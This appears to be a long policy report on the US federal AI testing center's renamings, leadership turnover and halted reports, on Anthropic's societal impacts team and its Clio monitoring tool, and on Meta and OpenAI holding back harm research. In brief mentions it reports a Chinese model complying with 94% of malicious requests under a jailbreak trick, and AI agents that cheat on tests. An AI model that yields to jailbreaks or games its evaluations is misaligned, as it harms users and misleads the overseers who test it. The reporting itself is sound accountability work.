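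The center also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and tracks how American and foreign systems compare. It is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty can conflict with testing. If the center found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify rules that the center is supposed to oppose.

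### What the center published

NIST's undated list of the center's publications and announcements shows what it did as CAISI:

- It evaluated Chinese models, first several from DeepSeek in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released that June.
- It published one paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on how organizations monitor AI systems after release.
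- It helped write key practices for measuring AI systems with an international network of similar institutes.
- It carried out another joint project with the British institute.
- It signed agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support testing of the models that agencies purchase.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek, the center found that the company's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also measured political content in these foreign models, finding that they repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American ones did.

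Apart from the joint project with the British, the named models the center has assessed since the renaming all come from China. These reports are useful to an administration that was considering restrictions on Chinese models by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. There is also a practical reason for the pattern. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models for anyone to download, so the center can test them without permission and publish its results without a dispute over trade secrets. To test an American company's unreleased model, it needs the company's cooperation, and the company can set conditions.

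### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns to direct the center, and he left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

It was fair to ask about Burns's past job at Anthropic, because the director tests the models of Anthropic and its rivals and should not have a stake in the outcome. Usually, a director in this position sells any shares and stays out of decisions about the former employer. The administration had been more relaxed about other people's ties to the industry. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*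 (2026). If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of whom he had worked for, not because of a dispute over his findings. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a handful of companies, so a rule against former Anthropic employees would shrink a small pool of candidates.

Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. He probably wasn't pushed out over his political connections, but nothing public rules out a disagreement over the work. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the center has had no permanent head since.

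### Testing before release, and a halt in reports

In June 2026, between Burns's dismissal and Fall's resignation, Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government examines frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) attributes the order to concern about the models' cyberattack abilities. The administration asks companies to allow 30 days for the review. The center has a role in this system, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried on October 12.

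In principle, the order improved the center's access to data, which is often the hardest thing for independent researchers to get. Early access lets testers find a flaw while the company can still fix it cheaply. But companies can decline, and those that take part can reasonably expect the government not to discuss an unreleased product publicly.

The center then stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to a November AP report that does not name them. The administration has not publicly explained the change.

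The halt was either shorter or narrower than AP implied when it wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes an entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14. The center must also have published its paper on incident readiness after September 29, because the paper carries the center's new name. The center may have paused its reports and then resumed them, or the halt may have applied mainly to American models.

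Politics is only one possible cause. Fall left in July, and an office without a permanent director may have nobody willing to approve a report that will annoy a large company. The June order probably also gave the center more results from unreleased models, which are harder to publish than results from models anyone can download. A finished report and the name of the official who stopped it would settle the question. Wired's sources described such a report for 2024, but AP's sources did not describe one for 2026.

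### Reporting to the White House

On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026), which gave the center its third name. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms mean the same thing for now and the order carries no penalties, but a White House adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower one, laws that rely on the present definition could cover fewer products.

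On October 12, CNA, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Six months earlier, in about April, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center. Burns lost his job that same month. White House involvement in running the center therefore began well before the summer's AI incidents.

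In November, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

A White House official had already argued for the move to The Information, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. There is evidence for this. The Commerce Department took part in Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July, but the center was not on the list of participants. Even an independent evaluator does little good if nobody consults it. Some of the people AP interviewed thought that working near Trump could bring the center more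 attention and perhaps more money.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy, and puts this ahead of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He pointed to the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, who include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

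The White House is in a long legal fight with Anthropic and has signed an accord with six AI companies, including Anthropic. A harsh report on Claude from a center that answers to the White House would look like revenge, while a positive report on a company whose president donates to Trump would look like a favor. Many people would not believe either report, even if it were accurate. That would also hurt the administration, which needs companies and foreign governments to trust American tests.

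The center could work closely with the White House and still keep some independence if its leaders briefed the White House on every result while NIST kept the sole right to decide what to publish and when. An informal arrangement makes this harder because there is no written rule about who may delay a report, so an employee who objects has no rule to cite.

### Since the November report

Less than two weeks after AP's November 8 story, Axios reported that Cairncross was leaving. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Davies has held the Pentagon job since December 2025, so she held it when that office told staff in March to remove Anthropic's products. If she takes over Cairncross's share in running the center, the official whose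 office carried out the ban on Claude will help supervise the government's tests of it. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has announced whether she will.

On November 24 the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are due by February 22. In AI safety, "uplift" usually means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, for instance whether a novice gets further in planning a biological attack. The draft shows that the center still publishes on a central question in risk evaluation, but because the document is about method, it can't embarrass any particular company.

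The companies that signed the September accord met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, another Reuters report, mentions no role for the center. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, had raised this problem with AP, asking "what role does government testing actually play" if companies are supposed to set up their own testing and pay outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester does not depend on fees from the companies it tests.

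The administration is also getting advice on AI risks from other bodies. Clayton's force is due to report on risks and opportunities around the start of February. Trump has asked his council of science and technology advisers, on which Sacks now sits, for a report on risks. Both reports will come from officials and advisers, whereas the center runs its own tests.

### Ten million dollars

According to AP, the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. Its budget is the same as in March 2024, although it has since taken on work involving foreign models, federal purchasing and testing before release. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. AP calls the center "tiny" and says it has lost staff. The planned transfers would remove another three people, all senior.

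Funding matters more as the tests get harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation and is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. To catch those, someone has to examine each step, which takes far more time. The center has worked on a related problem, agents that cheat on tests, but a small staff can do step-by-step reviews for only a few models a year.

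The center's funding has stayed at the amount it started with under the Biden administration, so flat funding does not prove political punishment. It does limit what the center can study. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may want a respected federal tester because a good result would reassure customers, or because it prefers one federal office to many state laws. A company lobbying for its own examiner's budget raises concerns about regulatory capture, though the money would come from Congress.

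The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name, as did the international network of such institutes, but it kept a much larger budget. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States among the network's ten members and reports that the group met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on best practice. The American center's new name is therefore a poor measure of its decline compared with its lost subjects, unfilled top job and missing reports.

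Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the center a permanent unit of NIST, which would make it harder for a future administration to close. A permanent unit could still lose its director within a week, so the law would also have to protect the director's job and set a deadline for publishing test results.

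## How does a company team that studies its own product's harms work?

The federal testing center examines models around the time of their release. After that, much of the research on how models affect users has to come from the companies, because they hold the usage records. Anthropic's societal impacts team does this research, and the company has published the team's methods in some detail.

Field (2025) profiled Anthropic's team in The Verge article *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. In December 2025 the team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Nearly every big AI company employs people to stop scams and bioweapons, but Field found no direct equivalent of this team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other main competitors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark invited the team's leader, Deep Ganguli, to join from a Stanford research institute, and Ganguli at first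 worked alone. He says his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that companies have reasons not to publicize, and to tell both the public and Anthropic's managers. The team has studied AI's effects on jobs, persuasion, elections and discrimination. Its work is subject to Anthropic's approval.

### How Clio works

Before Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the team could only test models and guess how people would use them. After the release, thousands and then millions of people used Claude, but the team couldn't see what for. Employees could have read the conversations, but people tell chatbots private things, such as details about their illnesses and employers. So the team built Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarize conversations in bulk. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to *Clio* (2024).

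Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain the method. Suppose a nurse asks Claude to help her write to the manager of a small clinic about her night shifts. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

1. Claude reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted, in two sentences at most. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The nurse's chat might become "The user asked for help writing to a manager about shift schedules."
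2. Another program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard sorting method then groups the summaries into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only a handful of people wrote about clinic schedules, their cluster disappears.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description. The nurse's cluster might be "Help draft messages to managers about work schedules".
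5. Claude checks each description for private information, and Clio removes the clusters that fail. Claude also arranges clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

The analysts see titles, descriptions and counts, but not the nurse's message. The process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, which helps explain how a team of nine could study millions of them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. An AI model did this grading, and it was about 98% accurate in a separate test. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could still extract private details from a local copy of Clio containing invented medical chats. They do not think Anthropic's later privacy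 audit rules out such extraction.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. Its trust and safety staff turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized employees can see those results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such a tool to violate civil liberties. The outside experts they consulted also raised the issue of government access to the data. That issue looks more pressing now that the Federal Trade Commission is demanding records from Anthropic.

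### What Clio can't see

Clio can't follow users after a conversation ends. If Claude deepened some users' depression, Clio might show that many people talk to Claude about feeling low, but it could not show whether they got worse. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that the team is "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be".

Clio also misses rare events, because one person planning something terrible does not form a cluster. And it can't prove that a kind of harm is absent. The 2024 study covered only people with free or individual paid accounts, and the team didn't publish an analysis of business use until September 2025.

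Clio is less reliable on harmful topics than on ordinary ones. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on invented conversations with known topics, it correctly categorized 94% of the ordinary ones but only 84% of those on harmful topics. Both tests measured only whether Clio could identify what a conversation was about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 paper did not validate questions about Claude's behavior or a user's emotional state, which a study of chatbots and depression would depend on.

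Anthropic also warns in the appendix that Claude tends to describe clusters in alarming terms, partly because its instructions slightly favor names that state a harm clearly. For example, Claude might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. This good advice also applies to Anthropic, which could not fairly cite a short list of alarming clusters as proof that Claude is safe.

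### Sexual content and spam

The team's best-known criticism of Anthropic was of the automatic filters meant to flag rule-breaking conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation in a sample from late 2024 was, and compared its ratings with the filters' results. The filters flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed sexual material that users asked Claude to translate. They also flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the filters missed.

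Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced search engine spam with Claude's free version. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time could not detect the network. A second group of accounts used identical prompts to get sexually explicit role-play, and a third was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all three groups.

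According to Field, the research led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse. McCain said Clio then became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". He also said he had been "pretty surprised" at how openly the team could describe the company's failures. The paper's co-authors include senior people such as Clark and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

This is good evidence that the team could publish criticism of Anthropic. But admitting these flaws carried little commercial risk, because the company could improve a filter and the spammers on the free version were not paying customers. A finding that Claude's most loyal subscribers were becoming dependent on it would be harder to publish, since fixing that problem could reduce sales. Measuring the same two clusters again would show whether the filters had improved.

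### Who chooses, who holds the data, who approves and who pays

The team had more freedom in choosing its questions than in other respects, and managers rarely assigned projects. Dario Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, not realizing that the team was already discussing how to do it. The result was the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that the index started with about a million conversations from one week, and that Anthropic publishes the data for outside researchers to review.

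The team also had data that university researchers can rarely get, which Ganguli gives as a reason for working at Anthropic. But the company owns the data, pays the salaries and decides what gets published. Two recruits, Kunal Handa and Saffron Huang, were choosing between the team and graduate school at MIT, and worried that they would have more freedom to publish unflattering results at a university. Ganguli told them that, in his experience, they could publish such results at Anthropic, but in the account he gave Field he did not mention any right to do so.

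Anthropic has since given outsiders such a right in writing. In 2026 it let a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and the evaluator METR design their own studies using Clio. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. The table compares their position with the team's.

| | Anthropic's team, 2025 | Outside groups, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Mostly the team | The outside group, after technical advice and a legal and privacy review by Anthropic |
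| Getting the data | Clio results and access to Anthropic's systems | Clio results that Anthropic staff had reviewed, with some clusters edited or removed |
| Publishing | Subject to Anthropic's approval | Contract limits Anthropic's review to privacy, help with breaking its rules, confidential information and accuracy |
| Jobs and money | Anthropic pays salaries and computing costs | Anthropic pays for the Clio runs, but the researchers work elsewhere |

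The outside groups' written right to publish is firmer than anything Field describes for Anthropic's own staff, but it has limits. "Confidential information" could cover a great deal at an AI company, and the groups never saw a conversation. Anthropic edited or removed clusters covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mostly because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all results for one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. Its suspicion may well be correct, but nobody outside the company can check without reading the conversations.

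Anthropic acknowledges in an appendix that it chose groups it already knew and trusted. METR's critics already accuse it of being too close to Anthropic, and free Clio runs will not reassure them. However, Anthropic reports in the same appendix that the corrections it requested concerned how the groups described Clio's methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations people were giving Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is mildly awkward for Anthropic because Claude makes mistakes. When Anthropic announced the results in August, Oxford and METR were still writing up theirs, so no seriously damaging result had yet tested the contracts.

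### The team's word for it

Ganguli told Field, "We've always had the full buy-in from leadership, no matter what", and said he had not once felt unsupported in four years. His colleagues mostly agreed, saying they had seen no concrete reason to worry so far.

An outsider can't confirm this. Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit to the company's San Francisco office and would not let her see the team's workspace, even in a photograph. Many companies restrict visitors, so that alone proves little. A bigger problem is that her sources were current employees who depended on Anthropic for their pay, and people who had found the place intolerable would probably have left. There is also no public list of studies that the team proposed and then dropped. If a manager had discouraged a project early, or a researcher had decided not to suggest it, the published papers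 wouldn't show it.

Ganguli's statement could also be true simply because leadership had never faced a hard choice. Field noted that Anthropic was then trying to calm a dispute with the Trump administration, and that an especially unwelcome report could disrupt that effort. She did not report that the dispute had changed any of the team's work.

The team members complained instead that they had too little time and too few people, and most wanted Anthropic to use their research more to improve its models and products. Ganguli met Kaplan every month, partly to discuss this, but did not speak to Amodei regularly. A company can let researchers publish whatever they like and still ignore their findings, so the complaint about how Anthropic used the research is a better measure of the leadership's support than the absence of censorship.

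People who left other parts of Anthropic have been more critical. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by VKTR, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the organization. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September caused the political controversy, said publicly that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). Neither man worked on societal impacts, and both described pressure in general, so their remarks are only weak evidence against Ganguli's account.

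### The Anthropic Institute

According to Ekpotu's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (2026), Anthropic introduced the Anthropic Institute, an internal research arm, on March 11, 2026. It combined the societal impacts team, the economic research team, and the frontier red team, which tests how dangerous Anthropic's models could be. The institute started with about 30 people. Clark, who had been head of public policy for more than five years, became its leader as "Head of Public Benefit".

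Anthropic had sued the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation days before. Clark told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that he had been thinking about such a role since November. He said the dispute had not "directly changed" the research plans but had "affirmed" the decision to tell the public more. His account of the timing is plausible, because hiring senior academics usually takes longer than a few days.

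One of the new hires, the economist Anton Korinek, was on leave from the University of Virginia. Having a job to return to made it easier for him to disagree with Anthropic. Another new hire, Zoë Hitzig, had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Clark expected the staff to double every year.

In May, Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas for the institute: how AI spreads through the economy, security threats and resilience to them, AI systems in real use, and AI's role in AI research. The old teams have kept their names and web pages. Anthropic's *Economics* page links to economic scenarios published under the institute's web address. The societal impacts team's page highlights the outside research pilot and a study of how much independence people give to AI agents. Anthropic's *Research* page listed 25 posts under that team's name in November and 30 on December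 1. The merger evidently did not stop the team from publishing, although the number of posts doesn't show how critical they are or which subjects the team avoided.

The team has also begun asking people directly about their experiences, which Clio cannot do. Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries answered an automated interviewer's questions about how AI had affected them and what they wanted from it. Interviews can reveal harm that occurs after a conversation ends, but only if the people harmed take part, and someone who stopped using Claude because it made them ill is unlikely to volunteer. The privacy rules are also looser than Clio's. In later interview studies, employees with a need to know can read the responses, and Anthropic may combine them with summaries of how participants use Claude.

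### Research under an advocate

The merger could protect the research by giving it a powerful defender. Ganguli had little contact with Amodei, whereas Clark co-founded the company and can argue with him directly. Anthropic also separated the institute from its public policy team, which Sarah Heck took over, so the people who lobby do not formally run the research. Outsiders can also hold Anthropic to the promise in its launch announcement that the institute would report "candidly" on what the company learns.

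But Clark still argues for policy. In September, NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) quoted him on the need for common safety standards and outside scrutiny, and he also supported restrictions on chip exports to China. Amodei was calling for an industry slowdown at the time. David Sacks already believed that Anthropic spreads fear to win favorable rules. He could now point out that the head of the research was also arguing for those rules, which would make even an accurate study of job losses easier for him to dismiss.

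The same interview shows why Clark's two roles fit together badly. When asked why Anthropic doesn't slow down by itself, he replied, "We have multiple times in our history slowed down", but did not explain what the company had slowed, when, or for how long. An independent researcher would want those facts before accepting the claim, and Clark was better placed than almost anyone to supply them. He also conceded that "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying".

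Clark told Field that he had "no concerns" about money, because businesses buy from companies they trust and Anthropic sees safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". This is a better reason to expect steady funding than a promise of generosity would be. But it applies only to research that builds trust, including research that admits a flaw Anthropic can fix. It gives the company no reason to pay for a study that would persuade customers to use Claude less. Since the share sale in November, outside shareholders can also ask Anthropic to fund the first kind of research and not the second, although as a public benefit corporation it may pursue aims other than profit.

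The institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. The company reserves some for the first stage of training its biggest models and divides the rest each week according to "what seems most important". Clark expects no conflict, but a long study of users' emotional dependence could lose out to a product launch even if no one intended to suppress it.

So the merger has probably made the research easier to fund and harder for skeptics to believe. Clark told Field that he and Amodei had recently agreed that openness is important even when it brings bad publicity. Anthropic could turn that agreement into a rule by giving its own researchers the publication clause it gave to Stanford, Oxford and METR, and by listing the studies they start as well as the ones they finish.

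## Why do companies drop or hold back research on harm?

A company may drop research on the harm its products do because the results could reduce its sales or help someone sue it or question it in Congress, or because officials hostile to safety work might punish it for studying the subject. Outsiders often can't tell which reason led to a cancellation, since managers seldom explain. Meta has left the fullest record, because employees leaked its documents and courts made it hand over more. Most of that record concerns teenagers on social networks and children in virtual reality (VR), but Meta also builds frontier AI models, and its studies of users are a close precedent for societal impacts research on chatbots.

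### The disclosure problem

A company that studies whether its products cause harm can create evidence against itself. Suppose a company runs a study and finds that its chatbot deepens some users' depression. If a family sues, its lawyers can demand the study in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, and use it to show both that the harm happened and that the company knew. Without the study, the family would have to prove the harm with evidence from outside the company. Because of this disclosure problem, pressure from people who want safer products can end the research that would make them safer.

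A company that monitors its product for harm can create evidence for lawsuits against itself, as OpenAI already has. The family suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide can cite his 377 messages about self-harm because the company's own systems flagged them. A company with no flagging system would have had no such count to hand over, even though its product would have been more dangerous.

Hearings have a similar effect, since a senator can read a company's research aloud to its chief executive only if that research exists. Claims in court can also be very large. Before a 2026 trial over whether Meta had misled the public about risks to teenagers, Meta told the court that the states' demands would come to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Meta had reason to make the demand sound extreme. But even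 a tiny fraction of that sum would far exceed any research team's budget, and a company lawyer who weighs the two will often advise against the research.

### Children in virtual reality

In the fall of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal research finding that Instagram could harm teenage girls. That October, Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then hides it when it dislikes the implications. Silberling (2025) reported in *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* that, according to the whistleblowers, Meta changed its rules for research on politics, children, gender, race and harassment six weeks after the leak. The Trump administration would later associate several of these subjects with "woke AI". But the reported restrictions came more than three years before Trump's orders,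 when the loudest complaint in Congress was that Meta did too little about harm.

Sattizahn (2025), a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that under the new rules, people studying safety or young users had to show a company lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said managers and lawyers decided which topics and questions researchers could pursue, softened or deleted findings, and had outside contractors keep reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them.

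Sattizahn's own VR research is the clearest example. In his first studies, 44% of users said they had experienced harm in VR during the previous three weeks. Much of that was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Women were about twice as likely as men to say that the harm had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn says that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. If he is right, Meta removed the questions to avoid having the information, not because it disputed the finding or doubted the method.

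*Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) gives a similar account of research on children. Savage was the first person at Meta to work full time on whether its VR software was safe for children, and the company hired her only in 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. She could not tell senators what share of children in VR had suffered bullying or sexual approaches, because Meta had not let her find out. She said that if Meta acknowledged that young children used the headsets, federal children's privacy law would oblige it to remove those children. Managers told researchers that the restrictions were for their own protection, to keep them out of any future "leaks". She doubted that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later, which suggests that the limits tightened while she worked there.

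Sattizahn and Savage were two of six current and former employees who gave documents to Congress. A week after the hearing, five senators from each party quoted some of the documents in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published. The letter describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When Meta's legal staff refused a study, they reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the company's reputation.

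Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples together "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She added that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at Reality Labs, its VR division, since early 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and had no blanket ban on research about people under 13. Savage (2025) answered in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that nobody had claimed a blanket ban. Sattizahn (2025) also wrote this, and said the real complaint was that Meta manipulated and deleted safety research.

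Both sides could be telling the truth, because Meta can approve 180 studies and still strike out the questions that matter most. The number of proposals it refused or rewrote would test the whistleblowers' claim. The senators asked for that number, along with the reasons and the names of the people who decided. They also asked for all of Meta's research on how common harm to young people is on its platforms. That request illustrates the disclosure problem, because a company that had done less research would have had less to send. The request about refused proposals instead discourages companies from blocking research, since it makes a refusal as awkward to explain as a finding.

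### A week without Facebook

In 2020, before the Haugen leak, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week in a project called Mercury. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta and other platforms found this in documents that Meta had to hand over, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts say that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One staff member insisted in private that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social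 Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied in a post quoted by Legal Reader that the project was a pilot designed to overcome "expectation effects", and that Meta ended it when it failed to do so. An expectation effect occurs when people feel better because they expected to. For example, someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after quitting, even if quitting itself had no effect. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but a study of quitting Facebook can't do the same because participants know whether they have quit.

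This objection is reasonable, and it may also explain the phrase that looks worst in the filing. If people had absorbed a hostile "media narrative" about Facebook, they would have expected to feel better without it, so the phrase could have been a researcher's point about method as easily as an executive's excuse. But the objection is a reason to design a better study or to publish the pilot with a warning, and according to the lawsuit, Meta did neither. In 2020, Meta had no earlier leak that it might have feared repeating. Unless the method really was the reason, the most likely one is commercial interest, because the study suggested that people were better off without Facebook.

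The districts' lawyers chose which passages to quote, so the full documents may make Meta look better or worse. Either way, a small pilot study that Meta considered a failure became an exhibit in a national lawsuit five years later. Lawyers at other companies could easily decide to discourage pilot studies.

### What the lawyers told the researchers

There is stronger evidence that companies hold back research because they fear lawsuits, since Meta's researchers wrote down what the company's lawyers had told them. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 and later obtained four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when other plaintiffs were already suing Meta over teenagers' mental health. Meta demanded the documents back, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to order their return.

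The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which researchers wrote that lawyers had told them to remove parts of their work. Those parts showed that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers are at their stage of development, and government investigators could use them. The researchers also wrote that lawyers had tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. Meta did not deny that the messages were genuine. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had actually engaged in such misconduct.

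Meta called the exchanges routine and said that no findings were "deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two California judges then reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and ruled for Meta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) recounts that the federal judge had statements from the employees that Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both survived. The two business groups argue that companies need frank advice about how an opponent might twist a careless sentence in a draft. That is a good reason to seek advice on wording, but a less persuasive defense of blocking a study.

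The D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand in July 2026, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge in California again protected the lawyers' advice but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

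The other California judge, in a Los Angeles state court, ruled that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its future research, how to describe the findings, and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a company can decide not to start a study and keep the reason secret, but it gets into trouble if it destroys a study it has already done.

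Courts can place some limits on this secrecy. During the states' trial in Oakland, Meta tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk", according to Daily Journal. But she also held that some of the communications were privileged and doubted that his testimony was relevant.

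Hostility to safety work played no visible part in this. Haugen, the senators and the state attorneys general all wanted Meta to do more to protect children. Their scrutiny was still worthwhile, because it produced nearly everything the public knows about Meta's research. Other companies may have treated their researchers the same way without a leak or a lawsuit to reveal it.

### OpenAI's economists

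The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from former and current staff. In October 2024 the company disbanded its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, and moved the team's economic research group elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) also reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months that year and that employees had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. These events happened before Trump returned to office, and the nine-day deadline suggests commercial haste.

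According to Gizmodo, Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the group had left, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned that September. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the group was torn between serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

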